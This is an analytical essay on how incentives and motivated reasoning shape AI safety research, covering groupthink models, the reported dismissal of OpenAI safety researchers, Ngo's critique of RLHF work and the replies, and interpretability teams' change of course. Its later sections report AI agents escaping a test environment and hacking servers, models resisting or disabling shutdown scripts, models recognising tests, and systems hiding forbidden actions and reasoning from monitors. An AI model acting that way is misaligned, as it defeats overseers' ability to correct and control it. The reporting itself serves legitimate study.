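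If the first two experts disagree, the next two start again from even odds. In a long enough line of experts, everyone ends up endorsing an unsound approach about 6% of the time. If incentives raise the chance of a favourable impression of an unsound approach from 0.2 to 0.7, and nobody allows for this, that figure rises to 84%. Copying alone does modest harm here because honest first impressions are usually right, but it does far more harm when the first people to speak have a stake in the answer.

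Real experts can give their reasons as well as their verdicts, and they don't take turns in a fixed order. A third expert who explained her doubts would make her evidence available to others. But someone who writes "most researchers think this is promising" in a grant application passes on the verdict without the reasons.

### Denial that spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members all see the same bad news and may all choose to ignore it. Their denial can spread even though they learn nothing from one another. In a cascade, by contrast, everyone reasons sensibly from what they have heard.

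The members work on a joint project. Each decides whether to make an effort, and each one's eventual payoff is

value of the project × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others].

Each member's effort is either 0 or 1, and 1 − *α* measures how much her outcome depends on her colleagues. The project's value is *H* after good news and *L* after bad news. In the meantime, members feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future. When bad news arrives, each member can either accept it and stop working, or put it out of her mind, feel hopeful and keep working.

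The result depends on the sign of *L*. If *L* is positive, the project is still worth something after bad news, so colleagues who deny the news and carry on benefit everyone. This makes the truth less unpleasant for a member and easier to face. If *L* is negative, the project now does harm, so colleagues who carry on make the truth more painful for her and give her more reason to deny it. One member's denial therefore makes denial more attractive to the others exactly when it hurts them, which Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

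If the harm is great enough, the same group could settle into either general realism or general denial. Let *q* be the probability of good news before any news arrives. Both outcomes are possible, for people with a middling taste for hope, if

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*).

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe that the project is going well. The right side is the harm that deluded colleagues do to a member, which she can avoid thinking about by sharing their delusion. If *H* is 10, *L* is −10 and *q* is 0.8, the left side is 4, and the condition holds when more than 40% of a member's fate depends on the others. If *q* is 0.7, the threshold rises to 60%. Groups that had good reason for optimism at the start are therefore more at risk.

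This fits evidence from firms whose staff own a large part of the company. Bénabou reports that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved out of it, although they could have at nearly any point. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the stock until the last day. He also cites a study which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers and other financial analysts to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble, and slower to sell afterwards. People who were merely lying to their customers would have kept their own money out of housing. However, Bénabou knew of no formal study of such denial across a whole firm, and relied on case studies and official inquiries.

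Denial may or may not be contagious among an AI company's shareholding employees, depending on whether they expect trouble to come before or after they can sell. Suppose a safety researcher sees results suggesting that her company's methods will fail on stronger models. If she expects her colleagues' denial to ruin the company while she still owns shares, each colleague who ignores the results gives her more to dread. But if their optimism keeps the share price high until she can sell, she benefits from it, and the model predicts that she will find the results easier to face. Nobody could escape a catastrophe by selling shares, so the fear of one could make denial contagious even among people who own none.

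Denial also tends to spread from managers to workers in Bénabou's model, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes harm the manager much less. A group that habitually ignores bad news can't fully enjoy good news, because its members can't be sure they haven't forgotten something worse. In the harmful case, this loss always outweighs the comfort of denial. A good test result wouldn't fully reassure a safety team with this habit.

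### Critics who keep quiet

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In October, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

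In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the way people had communicated about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, a colleague wondering whether to share a worrying result with an outside evaluator may keep quiet, because she may know only that three people lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information. Nobody has measured whether staff there now speak less freely, and the dispute itself quickly became public.

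Companies can also filter what their researchers say without punishing anyone. A former OpenAI employee told the outlet Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts, and that their comments mostly concerned appearances. He said this affects which projects people take on, because nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, and Transformer's main funder also funds much AI safety work.

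Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers produce equal numbers of encouraging and worrying results, and the company publishes 90% of the encouraging ones and 30% of the worrying ones. Three-quarters of the results outsiders see will be encouraging.

Researchers also hold back in interviews. In a forum discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that anyone who represents a large company in public is unlikely to speak their mind fully, and that listeners should allow for this. He admitted that people who heard him on a podcast might draw some wrong conclusions, but thought that what he could achieve inside the company justified this. He expected that an employee who kept saying inflammatory things would probably lose permission to give interviews but wouldn't be fired for her beliefs. His opponent replied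 that if a company won't let its researchers say in public that they find the whole situation insane, the researchers should consider leaving and giving that as their reason.

### What outsiders and newcomers see

Politicians and journalists rarely read alignment papers, but they can see that AI companies employ people to work on safety. Critch feared in 2018 that this would reassure everyone whether or not the relevant research got done. The DeepMind researcher's opponent went further and claimed that alignment researchers help to keep the race going, because companies point to their work as a reason to continue. If the researchers all resigned in protest, he argued, policymakers would notice.

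The DeepMind researcher doubted it. Much of the work of turning a model into a product involves getting it to do what people want, and a company could easily present this to a politician as alignment. Most people who do this work aren't thinking about AGI and wouldn't resign. If he is right, calling all of this work "alignment" reassures outsiders more than any individual researcher does. When a researcher leaves, the company loses her credibility but can keep using the label.

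Newcomers rely on similar signals. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Many newcomers have gone into mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Safetywashing*, called this surge "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Two academics gave a more mundane explanation in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Neither explanation shows that the field is bad. But a student may take its popularity as evidence that thousands of people independently judged the work important, when many of them were following the same few signals.

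Newcomers also can't see the work that people chose not to do. A researcher from a small alignment group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models better at acting as agents. It didn't publish them, because they would have sped up AI development. He thinks the group would have grown and become better known if it had pursued these ideas. A student choosing whom to imitate would then have heard of it sooner. Instead, the group got almost no credit for its restraint and struggled for some years to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026.

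He calls the wider effect of such rewards an "epistemic distortion field". Money, status and power lead people to find reasons why their work does no harm, and eventually their unspoken beliefs change too. He thinks intelligence gives no protection, because clever people find cleverer justifications. Others in the discussion objected that some people do turn down the money and see the situation clearly, and thought that communities that credit them for it would do better in the long run. The phrase describes an impression from years in the field. The experiments on debaters and advisers make it plausible but can't confirm that the effect holds over whole careers.

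### How well the commons repairs itself

In the same discussion, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that much alignment work does more harm than good had a long, civil exchange with the head of an Anthropic team that works on supervising very capable AI systems. The team head described himself as a central example of someone the argument was meant to persuade. He disputed much of it and said what further analysis might change his mind about what to work on.

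He then restated in his own words one of his opponent's points, that even if his research is useful, doing it under the banner of "AI safety" lends credibility to everything else under that banner. Someone whose livelihood depends on rejecting an argument doesn't usually help to improve it. He is only one person, and people like him may be more common among those who debate in public. But everyone can read the exchange, including students and funders who would otherwise see only that Anthropic has a team working on the problem.

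However, these debates mostly take place among people who know one another. Transformer describes a field whose researchers often live, work and socialise together in a few cities. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Friends can correct one another's mistakes but are less likely to notice assumptions they all share.

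Research on benchmarks provides a better test because the critics made specific, checkable claims. Other groups checked them with new models and methods, and Desai and colleagues published their data. Researchers have also produced safety tests that don't simply track capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites one called MASK, whose results showed that a model's honesty doesn't correlate with its general capability. So the correction has gone fairly well among researchers.

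AI companies have been slow to respond to criticism of BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. One part of BBQ gives the model enough information to answer correctly, and the designers included that part only for comparison. In 2024, Ren and colleagues warned that Google DeepMind had reported scores on this part as a measure of safety, although they closely track capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score still behaves more like a test of reasoning than of bias. Companies often report that score as their only bias result when they release a new model.

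## Alignment research inside AI companies, a disputed case

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (August 2026) is an insider's account of how alignment researchers at AI companies may have misled themselves. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and joined OpenAI in 2021. He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal over the past decade to make AI more capable, and that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" are now hard to tell apart.

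The researchers said they aimed to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo thinks they did the reverse. He uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to forecast on that scale. But he thinks nobody should trust great power to people who pessimize, or to a community that fails to hold them accountable.

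Ngo says incentives warped his own judgement too. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While preparing the essay, he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. His account is more believable because he gains little by admitting this, but he is still explaining an old decision with a theory he formed later.

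### Learning from people's preferences

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. The method is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down exactly what makes it good.

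Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both worked on RLHF at OpenAI, saw it as a first step toward scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check without help. Irving proposed debate between AI systems, the method Bob worked on in Wentworth's story. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person and several copies of a model split up a hard problem, and a new model learns to do what the whole team did. Both methods require training a model on human judgements, and RLHF was the simplest way to do that.

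The researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. They then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used similar techniques. It grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

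Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done little of this work differently. He points out that Christiano's theory relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, while the papers all added RLHF to improve performance. He also says that the next step in scalable oversight more or less never happened. But a researcher who sincerely thought RLHF had to come first would have written the same papers, so the papers are weak evidence of motive.

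### WebGPT and honesty

By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman explaining that this was an alignment project because, roughly, a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the work. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

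The link to honesty is weak. A model that can look things up should make fewer mistakes, but it can still mislead people, because honesty depends on whether it reports what it believes. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented under the essay that they had told everyone involved at the time that the argument was obviously bad. If this is right, the people who joined WebGPT had heard the objection and went ahead anyway. But Ngo is recalling Schulman's argument from memory five years later, and some who joined may have had better reasons.

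### Gopher and Sparrow

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, which had paid relatively little attention to language models. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as a way to improve the alignment of such systems. Ngo says Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

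Ngo recalls people arguing that good safety research required larger language models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach of reinforcement learning, in which systems learned from rewards in games and simulations. He thinks they were mainly finding reasons for what they already wanted to do, since anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then applied RLHF to them. Ngo considers this significant evidence that they didn't sincerely believe language models were safer.

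This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone might fear a system that learns nearly everything from rewards, yet accept a little reward training for a model that has learned mostly from human writing. The three companies also aren't independent cases, because Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. If these people had all sincerely adopted the same mistaken theory at OpenAI, they would have followed it at all three companies.

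### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. In a passage that Ngo quotes, the paper justifies this aim by arguing that most alignment research had been speculative, had dealt with very specialised systems, or had tested a technique on only part of the problem. It adds that anyone who can tackle a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that researchers no longer had one because large language models had given them a broadly capable AI to study.

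Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. He adds that he doesn't know which of the researchers were sincere.

The paper's reasoning is partly sound, since nobody can observe how a capable assistant misbehaves without having one. But the same reasoning would justify building every more capable system after it. Whether it justified building this one depends largely on how soon somebody else would have done so.

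Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that the company held Claude back for fear of speeding up the race. A commenter called this possibly one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, but wanted confirmation from someone with less of a conflict of interest. If Amodei's account is true, Anthropic gave up a chance at a large commercial lead, which would be odd if its concern for safety were only a pretext.

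### Speeding up now to avoid a jump later

Researchers often defended work that sped up AI with an argument about "overhang". If some ingredient of AI progress, such as computing power, accumulates for years before anybody makes full use of it, AI may then improve very suddenly, and people will have little time to study the systems in between. It might therefore be safer to make progress now, while it is still gradual.

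Made-up numbers can illustrate this argument. Suppose AI becomes worrying with 100 units of computing power and dangerous with 400, and that available power starts at 100 and doubles every year. If companies always build the largest systems they can, worrying systems appear immediately and dangerous ones two years later. If companies instead wait two years, they will start with enough power for a dangerous system and might go from worrying to dangerous in three months. In that case, starting early would bring danger forward by only three months and give people two years to study worrying systems.

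But impressive early systems may also attract investment. If computing power then quadruples every year, dangerous systems arrive after one year, 15 months sooner than if everyone had waited. People get 12 months with worrying systems instead of three, but they lose the 24 months they would have had before any worrying system existed. The early start helps only if a month of research on worrying systems is worth more than about 2.7 months of research without them.

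In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) thinks that most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk. He argues that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly. He would also rather see the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending heavily has less room to scale up suddenly.

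Ngo accepts that a bottleneck could work like this in principle, but he argues that people applied the argument to whichever ingredient they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back. They used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment, public understanding and getting more out of existing models. If all of these speed up, little is left to slow AI down later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always something no safety researcher has yet decided to work on.

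Hardware seemed the most likely limit, but spending on hardware for AI has since become vast. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. But Altman may have changed his mind, and Ngo offers no direct evidence of what Altman believed.

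One commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. The commenter wrote that everyone had agreed that work on capabilities would bring powerful AI sooner, and that the claim was only that AI would then improve more slowly at any given level of ability. Another reader, who used to find the argument extremely convincing, accepted that recent events were reasonable evidence against it.

The pattern Ngo describes could also arise if everyone were sincere. Suppose five researchers each work on a different ingredient of AI progress, and each expects the other four ingredients to limit that progress. Together they will speed up all five. The case for rationalisation is stronger when one person applies the argument to several ingredients. Ngo quotes Christiano applying it to RLHF, larger models and investment in AI agents, though Christiano may have believed it in each case.

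### Christiano's defence

Christiano stands by his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that he expected simple versions to run into difficulties, because people can't easily judge the consequences of an AI's actions and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. He wanted more researchers to work on these difficulties. But most people he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. By building a basic version, he could show that it worked and let others study how it failed. Debate would also need many of the same components.

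He doesn't think RLHF sped AI up by much. He argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more useful. He "wildly" guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also says that RLHF research shouldn't automatically count as alignment research, and that people should have to explain which important failures it addresses.

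Ngo finds this account defensive. Its main text doesn't mention ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier, or the finding that raters preferred InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out to him that InstructGPT had learned to please the same people who rated it, so the result probably exaggerates the benefit of RLHF. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much. When a commenter pressed him, he conceded that it might reduce the 100-fold figure a lot, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

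In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued about ChatGPT with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable". The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding about what to count. Habryka was including all the money going into AI, perhaps $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 1–4 weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

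Habryka later cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as evidence that RLHF mattered. Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. However, his account of the training relied on an outsider's guess.

Christiano also volunteered that he had wrongly expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models. They needed models about 100 times larger, so he could have left RLHF to other people and worked on something better suited to small models. He thought the main argument that safety-minded researchers had done harm was about their help in training language models, and had little to do with RLHF. According to Ngo, Christiano had opposed Amodei's push for larger models inside OpenAI, though Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's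 time there.

### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the longest replies to *What just happened?*. As he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking he would have done the same. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced they had.

Marks listed several ways in which things could be worse. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They produce a readable account of their thinking that people can monitor. They are also fairly useful for work with no checkable answer, such as investigating how another AI behaved. He thinks safety research contributed to some of this, and that building AI from language models also helped. He called the arguments about overhang "bad or half-baked in retrospect", although he works at one of the companies those arguments helped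 to justify.

He also thought alignment research would inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment problems. An example of alignment research speeding up AI therefore doesn't settle whether the research was worth doing. He defended starting with RLHF as good scientific practice. If researchers had tried debate first and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether the human ratings alone produced the result.

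Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably estimate what would have happened without the research. He thought the more important question was how much people had been rationalising.

Another commenter replied that Ngo couldn't avoid weighing costs against benefits. Many of the people he criticises agree that speeding up AI is bad, but believe their work does enough good to make up for it. To show that they failed by their own standards, he would have to show that the harm outweighed the good, or that their arguments were too poor for anyone to believe sincerely. The commenter wasn't persuaded that Christiano's defence was that poor.

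The same commenter objected to the term "pessimization". In its natural sense, people pessimize a goal if it would have gone better without them. Alignment might be further ahead if safety researchers had worked on nothing else, but this only shows that they also had other aims, such as gaining influence. If that counted as pessimization, effective altruists who work on AI would have pessimized animal welfare, because some of them would otherwise have worked on it. Ngo could reply that safety researchers declared one main aim and then changed it, but changing aims is different from making alignment worse.

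Some readers thought the overall effect had been good. One argued that the people who build AI ought to be people who worry about it. If everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from the companies 15 years ago, this reader said, Google, Facebook and universities would still have developed AI, though more slowly. But no company leaders would be on record about the danger, and anyone who warned politicians about it would look like a total outsider.

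Another reader thought that ordinary disagreement explained more than Ngo allowed. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the work of solving alignment can accept more progress in capabilities than someone who expects people to do it, without either being biased. But expecting AI to do the work is also convenient for anyone employed to build it, so a difference in assumptions doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

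A commenter observed that Ngo had incentives too, since his contrarian essays had brought him plenty of status and approval, perhaps more than he had at OpenAI. Ngo acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifices while enjoying prestige and wealth that he owed partly to OpenAI, and said this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice.

### Inferring motives from events

Ngo retracted one of his claims about motive. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. One reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's roles as team leader and the paper's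 senior author. He still suspected the source of being too charitable.

Much of the essay relies on the same inference from events to motives. But the events fit at least four explanations. The researchers may have made an honest mistake. The companies may have attracted people who already believed in this kind of work. The jobs may have changed what people believed. Or the researchers may have been right, and AI is safer than it would have been without them.

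Evidence of what people believed before taking a job helps to distinguish selection from a change of mind. Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time, and he says he still holds the same background views. His job there can't have given him the idea, though it may have made the idea harder to give up. He resembles Inés, who held her view before her company hired her, more than Karl.

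The opinions of people with nothing to gain are also informative. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised an OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could go. Ngo was surprised, and said the praise moved him a bit toward thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

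Researchers also reveal something about their motives when they give up money or influence. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, also left for a small theoretical research organisation. A commenter thought their leaving would be surprising if they had mainly wanted to do something that felt important. Ngo replied that a few more years at an AI company bring diminishing returns, so their leaving wasn't very inconsistent with his account. That may be true, but if both staying and leaving fit his account, neither is much evidence for it.

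Private documents from the time would be more useful than any of this. Ngo mentions a long, unpublished document that Amodei wrote around 2018 in favour of scaling up AI. Such documents might show whether people had safety reasons before they chose a project or added them afterwards, and whether they took objections seriously. They couldn't show whether the bets were correct, because nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without these researchers.

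Based on the public evidence, WebGPT is more likely to have been a product of motivated reasoning than Christiano's work on RLHF. WebGPT's connection to honesty was weak, and at least one colleague remembers saying so at the time. Christiano had explained his reasons before OpenAI employed him, and at least one demanding critic praised some of the research that followed.

### An offer from Resolution

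Ngo also described a lapse of his own in 2026. Resolution, a new AI safety organisation, had offered him a research scientist job. It aims to combine automated alignment research with deep theory and had recently raised $160 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Ngo accepted within days, but Resolution then withdrew the offer because it feared that his publicly expressed political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers.

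Ngo later wrote that he had made a significant mistake by accepting without thinking much more carefully about how joining might be bad. He was increasingly worried that Resolution would speed up capabilities, because an AI system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. He added that people in his community tend to avoid thinking about how incentives and power skew their reasoning, and that he had failed to account for this problem in his own decision even though he often discussed it in the abstract.

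By then he had lost the job, so he no longer had a reason to think well of Resolution and may have had some reason to think badly of it. But he already had the worry before he took the job. During the interviews he gave Resolution a document setting out his concerns about automating alignment research, then accepted the job without pressing anyone there on how they would deal with those concerns.

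## When adjacent work is worth doing, and doubts about the diagnosis

Karl and Priya run the same tests on the same chatbot, and both believe that the tests address the hard parts of AI safety. Karl believes it because he wants to, while Priya examined an argument carefully and missed a flaw. But a test gives the same result whoever runs it, so if Priya's tests are useful, Karl's are too. Benson-Tilsen's accusation concerns how a person came to hold a belief, though it is easy to hear it as a verdict on the work as well. All four combinations are possible:

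| | The tests are useful | The tests are useless |
|---|---|---|
| Motive shaped the belief | Karl finds that the chatbot talks some users out of seeing a doctor, and the company fixes it. | Karl's scores rise every year only because the models become more capable. |
| Motive played no part | Priya finds the same fault, and the company fixes it. | Priya reports the same rising scores and honestly misreads them. |

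Someone deciding whether to pay for the tests needs to know which column she is in, and she can't learn that from Karl's psychology. His psychology matters more when she has to take his word for something or when new evidence comes in. If a colleague points out the flaw, Priya will probably drop the claim, while Karl will probably look for another argument. Even if the tests are useful, both may be wrong about the hard parts. A company should fix bad medical advice, but that teaches us little about how to control systems far more capable than people.

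### The case for adjacent work

Critics may have misjudged which problems are hard. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, gave a precedent in the comments under Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*. Many older specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks only matched patterns, without real understanding, so building bigger ones looked to them like streetlighting. Gao thinks this view was reasonable, since early networks did fail at simple reasoning. But bigger networks turned out to be a large step toward general intelligence, and the approaches that tackled understanding more directly haven't done better.

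Gao chose this example with hindsight, so it can't show that avoiding the apparent core of a problem usually works. People building bigger networks could also see them improve on task after task, while alignment researchers get much less feedback of that kind. But the example shows that experts can be confidently wrong about where the core lies.

Step-by-step work may also solve the real problems eventually. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks the alignment field of 2024 would do so, with everyone working on whatever looked tractable. But he thinks it would take far too long, because there is a deadline and the solution requires ideas about minds that nobody has had yet. So he disagrees with the field partly about how much time is left.

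Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem, because a researcher should care how much difference her work will make. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Whether the reviewer is right depends on how the easy problems relate to the hard ones.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will solve an easy problem in time and a 2% chance that someone will solve a hard one, independently of each other. A researcher could raise the first chance by 1 percentage point or the second by 0.1. If either solution would be enough to keep people safe, the chance of safety is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* is the chance of solving the easy problem and *b* the chance of solving the hard one. If people need both solutions, it is *a* × *b*. Her work would raise the chance of safety by these amounts:

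| | She works on the easy problem | She works on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Either solution is enough | 0.98 points | 0.05 points |
| People need both | 0.02 points | 0.05 points |

Her abilities are the same in both rows, but the easy problem is about 20 times better in the first and the hard problem is two and a half times better in the second. Some critics of the field are sure the second row is right, because they consider the hard parts "defeaters", meaning problems that will ruin any plan that leaves them unsolved. Someone who favors the first row might expect good supervision of moderately capable AI systems to be enough, perhaps because those systems can then help with the rest. This is a disagreement about AI, and finding out why Karl believes what he does can't settle it.

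Useful results also often come from people working on something else. Little money goes directly to research on preventing ageing, for example, and most of the progress probably comes from the rest of biomedicine. In 2020, a writer on a forum for effective altruists argued that academia's contribution to AI safety was probably large for a similar reason. The writer compared headcounts, because nobody had a better measure, and found that the dedicated AI safety community was tiny compared with even one academic subfield. Some academic work on making present systems reliable also bears on long-term safety, so even after a heavy discount for academics' different aims, their contributions might add up to a lot.

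One respondent gave the argument roughly a 30% chance of being right, and estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of the valuable work because the core problems probably need focused attention. The respondent later concluded that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

Both could be largely right. Suppose there are ten outsiders for every dedicated researcher, and the dedicated researchers do 70% of the valuable work. Each dedicated researcher does as much of it as about 23 outsiders, but the outsiders still do 30%, and a funder would be wrong to ignore that. A single outsider, however, couldn't infer much about the value of her own project from that share.

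Companies also have a commercial reason to do some of the work. A developer who trained a robot to remove dust from a house might find it throwing out dusty valuables or ripping open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy the robot until someone had taught it what people want. This argument works best for faults that customers notice, but the faults that worry Soares might appear only after a system has become very capable.

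Some adjacent work may be worth more than alignment research, even by the standards of its critics. Writing as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen told readers that he doesn't especially think they should try to solve alignment, because stopping capabilities research is more important, so he thinks making risks visible may matter more at the margin. Wentworth dismisses several popular kinds of research as technically useless but grants that those that demonstrate frightening behaviour may have value as propaganda for AI safety.

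Karl could adopt this defence, but if his tests are valuable because they persuade officials, he should choose tests that officials can understand, publish the failures, and check whether anyone acts on them. If he adopts the defence and keeps running the same tests, it is probably just another reason for doing what he already wanted to do.

### Interpretability changes course

Two leading interpretability teams have publicly turned away from trying to fully explain how neural networks work. Their decisions are a good test of the diagnosis because both teams chose an easier goal.

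Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. It had hoped to reverse-engineer a network thoroughly enough to tell for sure whether it was being deceptive, but now considers this far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network to find out what it does, other parts can compensate and obscure the result. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use software tools, which gives researchers much more to explain. Meanwhile, models had started to do things worth studying directly, such as noticing when people were testing them. The team also thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and prefers research that would be useful by then.

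In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a success that required little understanding of the model. To weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. Nanda says the ambitious work on near-complete understanding was useless for this.

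In another case, Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. They never had to look inside the network. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even after this instruction.)

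A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long tried to break networks into components people could understand and describe how these worked together. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward work that would probably help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use. Models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to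 cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Finally, researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are making good progress in translating its internal activity into text.

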